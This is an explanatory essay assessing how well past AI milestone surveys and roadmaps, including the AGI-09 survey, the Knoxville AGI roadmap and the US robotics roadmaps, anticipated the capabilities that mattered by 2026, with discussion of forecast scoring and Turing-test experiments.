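# How well past lists of AI milestones anticipated the capabilities that mattered

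## What a milestone list is and how to judge one

A milestone list is a set of named achievements for artificial intelligence (AI), with or without dates, meant to mark the field's progress. Typical entries are folding laundry as well as a person and writing a song that reaches the top forty. Researchers have polled one another about machine intelligence since at least 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to show intelligence at adult human level. Later lists named narrow tasks that machines might manage much sooner, so people can check the forecasts without waiting decades.

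Lists come in three kinds. The first is the survey, in which experts estimate when each milestone will be reached. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known survey, conducted in 2016 with 352 machine-learning researchers. It covered 32 narrow tasks, several occupations, and "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when each narrow task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A single author's dated predictions, such as those the roboticist Rodney Brooks published in 2018, work like a survey with one respondent.

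Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities on published questions. The question's writer specifies in advance what will count as a yes. When the date arrives, somebody resolves the question by judging whether the event has happened, and every forecaster gets a score. People can revise their forecasts as news comes in, and the record stays public. The drawback is that questions must be precise enough to resolve, so writers tend to base them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to score AI systems.

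A roadmap lists what a laboratory or research community intends to build, often without giving probabilities. OpenAI's 2016 technical goals are an example. A missed goal is hard to interpret, because the lab may have misjudged the difficulty or found something better to do.

### Dates and coverage

A milestone list can have the wrong dates or the wrong milestones. The second problem concerns coverage, which is whether the list includes the capabilities that later mattered.

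The 2016 survey shows that a list can be fairly accurate about dates and still leave out important capabilities. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, estimated that the experts had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by early 2023, and judged that 10 were. But none of the tasks was to find a security flaw in software or a weakness in a cipher, and none described one system that could do most of the other tasks on request. By 2026 those were among the most consequential things AI could do. A list that included a general-purpose assistant but predicted it for 2060 would have the opposite problem.

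Coverage, meaning whether a list included the capabilities that mattered, is harder to measure than the accuracy of its dates. Scoring rules exist for dates, but they apply only to questions that somebody asked, so they don't penalize a list for what it leaves out. For a roadmap without dates, coverage is most of what can be judged.

### What a median date means

Surveys usually report a median, the middle answer of the group, which can be far from the mean. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 to say by what year they saw a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. (They also called this HLMI, though their bar is lower than the one in the 2016 survey.) They received 170 responses. The median year was 2040, and the mean was 2081.

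The 41-year gap comes from a few very late answers. Respondents could pick years from 2012 to 5000, and one answer of 5000 adds about 18 years to the average of some 160 answers but hardly moves the median. Müller and Bostrom also left out everyone who ticked "never", which was only seven people at the 50% mark but 28, a sixth of the sample, at the 90% mark. The published median of 2075 for "nine chances in ten" is therefore probably earlier than it would be if they had counted everyone.

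A median of 2040 means that the typical respondent gave even odds that the machine would arrive by 2040. Its arrival in 2030 or 2055 would not by itself prove the respondents wrong.

Such dates are also less certain than they look, because they depend on how the question is worded. The 2016 survey asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 45 years. It asked others a logically similar question, when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 122 years. Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. When respondents were asked how soon AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was 10 years, but when they were asked for the chance of it within 10 years, the median answer was 27.5%. Grace and colleagues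 found no clear guidance on which form gives better forecasts, so they averaged the two. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the result crossed 50%. Readers often call that year a median too, but it is not the middle of the individual answers.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is almost never simply right or wrong, so judging forecasters takes many forecasts. One test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten, the events they call 70% likely happen about seven times in ten, and so on. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of poor calibration from the United States Weather Bureau. In a run of 85 forecasts, it rained about half the time when the forecast chance of rain was 80% or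 more.

A good forecaster has to be calibrated and also has to distinguish the days when it will rain from the days when it won't. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score rewards both. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)². The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores, and lower is better.

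| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A 10% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very bad, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. But a good forecaster can still get an occasional 0.81. Someone who gives 10% to each of ten events, one of which occurs, averages (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09.

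Brier's reason for squaring the gap was to stop forecasters from gaming the score. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*. The score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what forecasters announce, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore get their best average score by announcing the probability they believe, and a worse one by announcing zero or one when they are not certain.

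A Brier score needs something to compare it with. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33. Brier himself used a tougher comparison, the score of someone who knows only how often the events happen overall. If it rains on three days out of ten, a flat 30% forecast scores 0.21. (Brier's own figure is 0.42 because his formula counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles the modern score.) The median forecasts in the 2016 survey scored 0.19 by Levermore's reckoning. That is comfortably better than chance, but only slightly better than the 0.21 that someone would have scored by knowing only that 10 of the 32 tasks would come true.

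### Language models and agents

Many of the capabilities these lists should be judged against came from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts the weights to make the error a little smaller. The program repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

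The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training as the stage in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the examples are text, the network is trained to predict what comes next. Predicting the next line of a physics solution takes some physics, and predicting the next line of a program takes some programming. The training text contains both, along with French translations, legal opinions and sonnets, so one objective trains many abilities at once, and nobody has to list them beforehand. A milestone list is poorly suited to tracking these abilities because it gives every task its own line and date.

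Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but isn't much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, then reward answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they reward correct answers. This kind of instruction training turned text predictors into the general assistants that ChatGPT made famous in late 2022. Developers later trained models to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which helped most in mathematics, science and code.

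An agent is a model that can use tools and take a series of steps without a person giving instructions at each one. Developers wrap the model in software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model plans a step, takes it, checks the result and plans the next one. It may be the same model that answers questions in a chat window.

Experts recognized most of the components of language models fairly early. Müller and Bostrom gave their respondents 17 options for what might contribute most to HLMI, though learning from text was not one of them. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48%. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together are close to what a language model requires, came fourth, fifth and sixth, each chosen by between 35% and 40%.

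### What counts as having mattered

To judge a list's coverage, we count a capability as having mattered if it had a large effect on at least one of four things: the number of people who use AI, the economic value AI produces, the conduct of science (including AI research), and security and safety. Within science, AI research deserves separate attention because a system that speeds it up can bring every other milestone closer.

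By December 2026 AI was having large effects on all of these, mostly through language models and the agents built on them. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users and introduces agents that take on ongoing responsibilities as well as single tasks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of US$17 billion for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, up from US$1.4 billion a year earlier. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers,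 while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

AI had progressed more slowly at physical work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, lists basic housework among the tasks that general-purpose AI could not yet do through a robot.

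These four measures are rough. People subscribe to a product that bundles hundreds of capabilities, so assigning users or revenue to any one milestone takes judgement. A milestone can also score high on one measure and low on another. A proof may delight mathematicians but earn nothing, and a weakness in a cipher matters enormously to security even if nobody pays for the discovery.

The yardstick also relies on hindsight. Few of the people who wrote the lists were trying to predict which capabilities would attract a billion users, so it would be unfair to mark them down for failing to do so. Grace and colleagues, for instance, developed their questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers, and the capabilities that interest researchers may not be the ones that sell. The date of the comparison also affects the result. Judging the lists in December 2026 favors entries about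 software over entries about robots, and if household robots become common in the 2030s, some entries that seem unimportant today will seem well chosen.

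## The 2009 survey and roadmap of general-intelligence researchers

By 2009 most AI researchers worked on specific problems, such as recognizing speech or filtering spam. A small community still pursued the field's original aim of building a machine with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, which they called artificial general intelligence (AGI). That year members of the community drew up two lists of milestones. The first, which included dates, came from a survey that three researchers carried out in March at the AGI-09 conference in Washington. The second was a roadmap without dates that grew out of an October workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee. Ben Goertzel, one of the community's leading figures, worked on both.

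### The survey at AGI-09

Twenty-one people took part. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, count eleven academics among them, six of whom were doctoral students. The others included researchers from companies and independent organizations, and a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. The survey asked them when AI would reach four milestones:

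- holding a conversation well enough to pass as a human (the Turing test)
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about nine years old
- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence

Participants gave a best guess for when each milestone would be reached, and the years by which they put the chance at various levels from 10% to 90%. For the Turing test, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to the *AGI-09 Survey* summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Müller and Bostrom give the 50% years for third-grade problem solving (2030) and Nobel-quality science (2045). The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) puts the median for superhuman AGI at 2045 as well. Individual answers varied a lot. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post on the news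 site Slashdot, destinyland counted seven participants who expected Nobel-quality work within 20 years.

These figures come from only 21 people, so one person changing their answer can move the median. Müller and Bostrom add that participants filled in the survey on paper and not anonymously, and that nobody knows how many people declined. The participants were also attending an AGI conference, and AI Impacts thinks they were probably much more optimistic than other experts. An earlier poll supports this. At a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI's founding workshop, 100 of the 123 people who answered chose "more than 50 years" or "never" when asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The AGI community was still optimistic in 2011, when nearly half of the 60 people in AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, a poll at the same conference, expected AGI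 before 2030.

The selection bias pushed the answers in the direction that events later took. That doesn't mean the participants understood how AI would develop, since their views on methods and money, discussed below, suggest that many expected a different route.

The researchers disagreed about the order of the milestones, except that nobody put superhuman intelligence before the others. Goertzel and colleagues report some of the arguments. One participant thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to pass the test would also have to hide how clever it was. Another said both needed the same kinds of intelligence, but the Turing test also required faking human irrationality and emotion. A third thought the third-grade exam might come first, since advances in language processing could be enough to pass it without producing a machine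 as intelligent as a third-grader.

### The Turing test in 2025

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. In the three-party form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. People have since used the name for many variants, and some of the AGI-09 participants asked which one the survey meant. According to AI Impacts, the organizers told them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one.

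Language models came close to passing the Turing test in 2023. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public version of the test online. With the best instructions they found, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of its games, compared with 66% for human players. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, passed in 22%, slightly more often than GPT-3.5.

The same two researchers then ran a controlled experiment in the three-party form. They released the results in 2025 and published them in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 people from a website that pays research volunteers, and randomly assigned each to be a judge or a human witness. A judge chatted with a person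 and a model side by side for five minutes, then decided which one was human. Some models received only a short explanation of the game, while others received a "persona" prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang.

Judges had to pick one of the two as the human, so a machine they could not tell from a person would win half the time. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, well above half. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56%, too close to half to distinguish from chance. Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa won 38%.

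A score near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, which won only 23% of its games, so the judges could evidently tell some machines from people. Inattention also can't explain a score of 73%.

The experiment used five-minute conversations, the version of the test that the AGI-09 organizers had told people to ignore. Jones and Bergen later repeated it with 205 new participants and a 15-minute limit, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5, but because the model and the time limit both changed, the drop can't be attributed to the longer conversations. LLaMa won 56% both times, while ELIZA fell to 17%, so the extra ten minutes seem to have helped judges against a weak machine but not against a strong one. Fifteen minutes is only a quarter of an hour-long test, and these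 results don't show what a judge with expert knowledge could do in the full hour.

Conversation is also only one kind of imitation. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and guessing where a person would look in a picture. Across 72,191 tests with human and AI judges, they found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing.

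If the 2025 result counts, it came 15 years before the survey's even-odds date. A straight line between the medians for 2020 and 2040 implies that the typical participant gave it about a 20% chance of happening by 2025. This is a mild surprise, and well-calibrated forecasters should encounter such surprises fairly often.

The participants who worried about hiding intelligence correctly identified what would be difficult. Dolan reports that judges tended to pick the witness who made typing errors, didn't know things or answered informally. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than the logical ability Turing probably had in mind. But the 2009 participants overestimated how much work it would take to imitate people. One saw no good reason to spend time and money on teaching a computer to imitate human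 foibles. Nobody had to build that skill separately, because a language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, foibles included, and Jones and Bergen needed only a prompt to bring them out.

### The order of the milestones

The table compares the survey's median dates with what happened. The dates in the last column depend on how strictly one reads each milestone.

| Milestone | Median year for even odds | When AI reached it |
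| --- | --- | --- |
| Third-grade problem solving | 2030 | By 2023, as a written test |
| Turing test | 2040 | 2025, in short conversations |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | 2026, in mathematics |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 | Not yet, if it has to cover every kind of task |

The date for the third-grade milestone is approximate because nobody was paying attention when AI reached it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did well on exams for university applicants and lawyers, so a written test for nine-year-olds was no longer interesting. AI Impacts describes the milestone as passing an online third-grade test, which is much easier for a language model than doing everything a third-grader does in a day. The participant who expected progress in language processing to be enough to pass the test was right.

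Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 meets any reasonable standard for Nobel-quality science. An earlier date is arguable, because half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold counts, Nobel-quality science came before the Turing test, as some of the participants had argued it might. But the prize honored the people who built the program, and AlphaFold could not have chosen the problem or written up the result. Counting it would also let narrow tools meet the milestone, although the survey was about general intelligence.

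Leaving out AlphaFold, the milestones were reached in the order of the median forecasts, but each came early: third-grade problem solving by about seven years, the Turing test by 15 and Nobel-quality science by 19. The survey was furthest off about the gaps between them. The medians put Nobel-quality science 15 years after third-grade problem solving, but it took about three. A person needs decades of study to get from one to the other, and the participants may have imagined a separate research program for each. Developers instead reached one milestone after another by improving the same kind of model, adding data and computing and training it to reason. The three forecasting errors are therefore not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models would have predicted all three milestones too late.

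### Money, methods and bodies

The survey also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Most participants thought the money would have little effect, and their dates moved by only a few years. Goertzel and colleagues list the reasons. Researchers would spend their time on administration and on chasing grants. A rich field would suppress dissent. Planners would choose the wrong approach, as several participants thought Japan had done with its Fifth Generation computer project in the 1980s. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, which money can't buy. These were people who stood to gain from a flood of funding, so they probably meant what they said. (AI Impacts notes one flaw: because of a typing error, some participants saw $1 billion in the question instead of $100 billion.)

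Spending reached that scale in the 2020s, mostly from technology companies and largely for computing. The money mattered a great deal because no small group of dedicated theorists could have paid for the chips needed to pre-train a leading model. The participants seem to have pictured the $100 billion as salaries and grants, and in their published comments they never based their case for extra funding on buying more computing power.

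The experts' advice to spread modest sums among many groups was still sensible given what anyone knew in 2009. Money helps most when a method improves as people spend more on it, and nobody had yet shown that such a method existed for general intelligence. The survey listed eight possible approaches, including neural networks, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded knowledge base. No single technique won much support, though probability theory did best. A strong majority preferred to integrate several approaches in one design. If a government had spent $100 billion on the experts' favorite that year, it would probably have bought a very large hybrid system rather than a language model.

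A few participants were convinced that robotics was the way to AGI in the fairly near term, while the rest thought robots were probably unnecessary. The majority view has held up well for the first three milestones, all of which AI reached through text. Opinion looked less settled in Müller and Bostrom's later survey, where 35% of respondents chose "embodied systems" (systems that sense and act through a body) as a promising approach and only 4% chose "robotics". Apparently many experts thought that a mind needs a body but did not expect roboticists to supply the missing ideas.

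Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) formally wrote up the survey in *How long until human-level AI?* They stress the experts' strong disagreement and conclude that near-term human-level AI deserved serious consideration. The survey's best anticipation of what would matter was an unprompted comment by one participant, who predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all the intellectual work of "doctors, lawyers, scientists, or programmers" for pennies an hour. This has not fully happened, though the prediction runs until 2039. The comment mentioned programming and the economics of office work, which none of the four milestones did.

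### The Knoxville roadmap

A survey with four distant milestones can't show whether the field is a quarter of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that it may be fairly easy to say what would count as full AGI, such as a robot that can graduate from university, but that measures of partial progress remain controversial. Researchers at the Knoxville workshop tried to supply such measures. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the outcome in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. It gives no dates, so it can be judged only on which capabilities it covers.

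The twelve authors struggled to find a starting point because each school of AI made different assumptions. They settled on the one example of general intelligence everybody knew, a growing child, and mapped its development from birth to adulthood.

The vertical axis comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children pass through four stages. In the first two years they learn to perceive and move, which includes reaching, grasping, crawling and looking for hidden objects. From two to six they learn to use language, draw and form mental images. From six to adolescence they learn to reason about classes and numbers, and after that they learn to reason deductively and think about hypothetical events.

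The horizontal axis comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied how children learn from other people. It has three parts. In internalization, a child's habit of thinking out loud gradually becomes silent thought. The "zone of proximal development" is the set of things a child can do with help but not yet alone. "Tools of intellectual adaptation" are the books, calculators and computers that a culture passes on. Adams and colleagues placed these ideas from left to right as if they were stages, though they are not really stages. Full human-level intelligence is in the top right corner, where an adult reasons abstractly and uses everything the culture provides.

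The workshop filled the map with 14 areas of competence: perception, attention, memory, reasoning, planning, learning, motivation, emotion, communication, social interaction, understanding of oneself and others, physical action, building and creating, and quantity. Each has subareas. Perception, for example, includes smell and taste, and understanding others includes knowing that a person who left the room will look for a ball where they last saw it. The authors called the list intuitive and did not claim it was complete.

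They tested these competences through scenarios, each combining a set of tasks with a place to perform them. They announced seven scenarios and described six under their own headings. The map shows a seventh, the employment test of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, in the corner for human-level AGI. Nilsson had argued in 2005 that real human-level AI could automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted researchers to build one general system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, instead of a separate program for each.

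The coffee test is the scenario that became famous. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, had doubted that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a procedure. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose occupant has no connection with the developers. It knocks, explains itself and waits to be invited in. Then it finds the kitchen, locates the coffee and equipment, makes a cup to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. It must cope with being at the wrong door and with a coffee pot that has a part missing. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice, and considered it about as demanding as a Turing test for a machine with a body. They also thought it would be very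 hard to cheat, since storing a sequence of movements for every coffee maker in every kitchen would cost more than building a robot that learns.

### How the scenarios stand

Adams and colleagues never wrote full tests for most of the scenarios, so deciding which ones AI has met takes judgment.

| Scenario | What the system must do | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass children's assessments | Met, first for text and then for picture books |
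| School | Keep up with a high-school class, academically and socially | Academic part met; social part largely untested |
| Story and scene comprehension | Retell a story as a film, and describe a film in words | Mostly met |
| Preschool | Learn and play like a young child, in a robot or virtual body | Verbal tasks met; robot version open |
| Video games | Learn games that the developers have never seen | Partly met |
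| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Open |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do most of the tasks that people do for pay | Open; much closer for office work than for manual work |

Reading was the first skill on the roadmap that AI systems acquired. By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, language models could answer questions about a passage, say what it implied and comment on the author's purpose. Adams and colleagues called that last skill the role of "text critic" and considered it new to AI. The curriculum's books for beginning readers are mostly picture books, however, and widely used models did not begin to accept images until 2023.

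The academic half of the school scenario was within reach at about the same time. Its example task is to start from a few concepts, such as number, variable and function, and work through a textbook using the methods it teaches. But the scenario also placed the system in a real classroom as a character on a large screen, and surveyed the other students to measure how well it got on with them. Language models help a great many students with their homework, but that is not the same as being a member of a class.

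Story and scene comprehension followed as developers extended the models to take in and produce video. Language models can handle the preschool scenario's puzzle about where someone will look for the ball, but they do not help much with another of its tasks, in which a teacher moves the robot's body into a position and the robot must stand up straight and then return to that position.

The video-game scenario is the hardest to classify. In 2015 a DeepMind program learned dozens of old Atari games from the screen and the score, but it had to be trained separately on each one. Language models have since played through long commercial games with some supporting software, but their training data included text about those games, and the scenario calls for new games that the system must work out by experiment.

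A language model can now do parts of the coffee test: it can manage the conversation at the door, plan the steps, and explain why a drip pot works without its lid while a percolator doesn't. Finding and handling the objects in an unfamiliar kitchen remains the hard part, and general-purpose AI in robots still couldn't do this kind of housework at the end of 2025. The researchers had expected the test to show whether a machine could bring all its abilities together, but so far it has mostly shown how far physical manipulation lags behind the other abilities.

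The map was based on childhood, so it put reaching and grasping at the beginning, but AI learned in a different order. Making coffee is a task for a ten-year-old and the school scenario is one for a teenager, yet AI could do algebra homework years before it could be trusted to make coffee.

### What the roadmap left blank

In a section on "remaining whitespace", Adams and colleagues named three areas that their scenarios covered poorly or not at all. The first was art, including literature, musical composition and dance. The second was structured social interaction, such as negotiation, joint decisions and leadership. The third was skills that combine many abilities, such as complex rescues, shopping in person and "skilled human assistance".

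This list of omissions anticipated what mattered later better than several of the scenarios did. Writing and making pictures were among the first things that many ordinary people did with AI. Skilled assistance, if it includes help with a letter or a spreadsheet, describes the product that more than a billion people now use every week, though the authors may have meant physical help, since they listed it beside rescues and shopping. They had seen that these areas were missing, but did not suspect that AI would succeed in them before it succeeded in the preschool scenario.

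Neither programming nor research mathematics appears in the roadmap's scenarios, its list of competences or its section on whitespace. The area called "quantity" covers counting, arithmetic with small numbers, comparing the sizes of things and measuring with simple tools. The most advanced mathematics in the roadmap is a high-school textbook. Nilsson's test, at the end of the roadmap, does include programmers and mathematicians, because people pay them, but it also includes every other paid occupation, so it doesn't indicate which jobs machines will learn first.

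The gap also spoils the roadmap's measure of progress. Adams and colleagues suggested that doing well on tasks from half of the competence areas, in several scenarios, would justify a claim of "very substantial progress", and that at 90% a system's makers could say they were almost there. On a rough count, current models do well in about ten of the 14 areas. Physical action is the clear exception, and it is hard to say what would count as motivation or emotion in a language model. That puts AI at about 70%, which sounds plausible. But the scale has no marks between a good high-school student and a machine that can do nearly any job. It would have given much the same reading in 2024 as in late 2026, even though AI went from solving textbook problems to solving famous open ones in that time.

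The roadmap anticipated more than its map suggests. Its first requirement, adapted from earlier work by John Laird and Robert Wray, was that a new task should not require reprogramming the system. The roadmap contrasts this with Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and would have needed extensive reprogramming to work in insurance. People now give language models new tasks by describing them. Being able to take on new tasks this way has arguably done as much as any other property to make the models useful, and no list of separate tasks can express it.

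Adams and colleagues also worried that someone might complete a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs with a selector to choose among them. To discourage this, they proposed testing each system on a few dozen related tasks in surroundings its developers had not seen. Developers of language models had little reason to build such a bundle, because training one model on everything worked better.

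The roadmap's most important choice was to leave open which competences had to come first. Some researchers, including those working on deep learning, the approach that later produced language models, often assumed that perception and movement should precede language, while researchers who favored logic tended to start with language and reasoning. A fixed order would have favored one group over the other. The authors also knew the argument that general intelligence can develop only in a body like ours, but they did not make a body a requirement. Several scenarios therefore let a system skip seeing and moving. In the school scenario, it receives the textbook in electronic form, and hidden human helpers can, if necessary, turn the speech and gestures in the classroom into symbols for it. The reading scenario needs no body at all. Language models fit these two scenarios, which a stricter roadmap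 would have postponed until robots could walk.

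## Two robotics lists: the United States roadmaps and Rodney Brooks's 2018 predictions

In May 2009, five months before the Knoxville workshop, a group of American roboticists took a roadmap of their own to Congress, this one with goals for five, ten and fifteen years ahead. The group has published new editions every few years since. Like the roadmaps, Rodney Brooks's list of January 2018 covers self-driving cars, robots with capable hands and machines that help people at home, but he wrote it for the opposite purpose, to dampen what he considered hype. By December 2026, enough of both lists' dates had passed to show whose were better.

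### A roadmap for Congress

Henrik Christensen, then at Georgia Tech, led the first edition of *A Roadmap for US Robotics* for the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. It had 120 contributors from industry and universities, according to the 2020 edition (Christensen, Amato and colleagues, 2021). One of the first edition's lead authors was Sebastian Thrun of Stanford. The year that edition appeared, he also started Google's self-driving car project, which later became the taxi company Waymo. The Computing Research Association's web page for the roadmap links to an essay by Brooks, so the group knew of him.

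The roboticists wanted research money and got some when their roadmap led to the National Robotics Initiative, which four federal agencies launched in 2011. More than 160 people, including industrial users and officials who run government research programs, met in five workshops for the second edition, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013). More than 150 researchers contributed to the third edition, which came out on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. Christensen hoped to lay the groundwork for whoever won.

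A roadmap goal is partly a forecast and partly a pitch for investment. The 2013 authors conceded that their scenes of future factories "may seem far-fetched today", but thought fifteen years would be enough "with appropriate investments". Roboticists also used the goals to judge their field. *Next Generation Robotics*, by Hutchinson, Kosecka and colleagues, called the roadmaps "a metric by which to measure progress". *Robotic Hand Technologies and Performance Benchmarking*, from the US standards agency NIST, cites the goals for hands.

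The table gives three sets of goals from the manufacturing chapter of the 2013 edition. Foresight Institute's *CCC / CRA Robotics Roadmap* quotes the 2009 versions, which are nearly identical, so each goal has two due dates, four years apart.

| Capability | Five years (2014, then 2018) | Ten years (2019, then 2023) | Fifteen years (2024, then 2028) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City driving | "any modern town or city with clearly lit and marked roads" | "any city and on unpaved roads", as safely as the average human-driven car | "any environment in which humans can drive" |
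| Setting up basic assembly work for a new product | "in under 24 hours" | "in one 8-hour shift" | "in one hour" |
| Human-like hands | Simple hands: "robust whole-hand grasp acquisition" | Hands with ten or more joints: "limited dexterous manipulation" | Hands with a nearly human sense of touch, able to handle what factory workers handle |

### The driving goals

Self-driving cars missed the five-year goal in both 2014 and 2018. Waymo first offered driverless taxi rides in 2020, within a limited area, according to Wikipedia's *Self-driving car*, and as of late 2025 no system could drive itself everywhere. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists five American cities with a Waymo service at the end of 2025: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo had promised five more for 2026. Amazon's Zoox covered small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and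 Tesla's taxis in Austin still had a safety monitor on board when carrying paying passengers.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July, Brooks (2026) expected Waymo to reach its ten cities. He also reported that it had pulled back from freeway driving in May after several safety incidents. Ten cities, added one at a time, fall far short of "any city", so the ten-year goal has failed too, regardless of how crash rates compare.

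The target date for self-driving cars also kept moving. In UC San Diego's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016), which announced the third edition, researchers said that self-driving cars had "far outpaced" the predictions of 2013. Yet the 2016 edition neither brought the ten-year goal forward nor made it harder. Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016) quotes the same goal as before, which was for cars to drive in any city and on unpaved roads as safely as the average human-driven car. The target date was 2019 in the 2009 edition, 2023 in the 2013 edition and 2026 in the 2016 edition.

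Lack of investment could explain many of the roadmap's missed goals, but it is a weak explanation for the self-driving one, since Waymo alone raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities in 2025. Christensen made his boldest forecast in 2016, when he told an audience that children born then would never have to learn to drive. That forecast is still open because those children turn 16 in 2032.

### Assembly lines and hands

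The assembly goals are harder to check than the driving goals, although they look more precise because they include a number of hours. The roadmap did not define a "basic" assembly operation, including how many steps it had or how often the robot had to succeed. The 2013 roadmap described Baxter, a $22,000 robot from Brooks's company Rethink Robotics that a worker with little or no training could program by demonstration. A factory could plausibly have taught Baxter a simple job within a day, which on a generous reading meets the five-year goal.

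On a stricter reading, the field was behind schedule. According to Xconomy, Christensen said in 2016 that progress had been slower than expected on dexterous grippers, intuitive controls and making hardware and software work together. A factory needs all three to set up a new line quickly. The one-hour goal set in 2009 was due in 2024, and optimists and skeptics could still disagree about whether it has been met.

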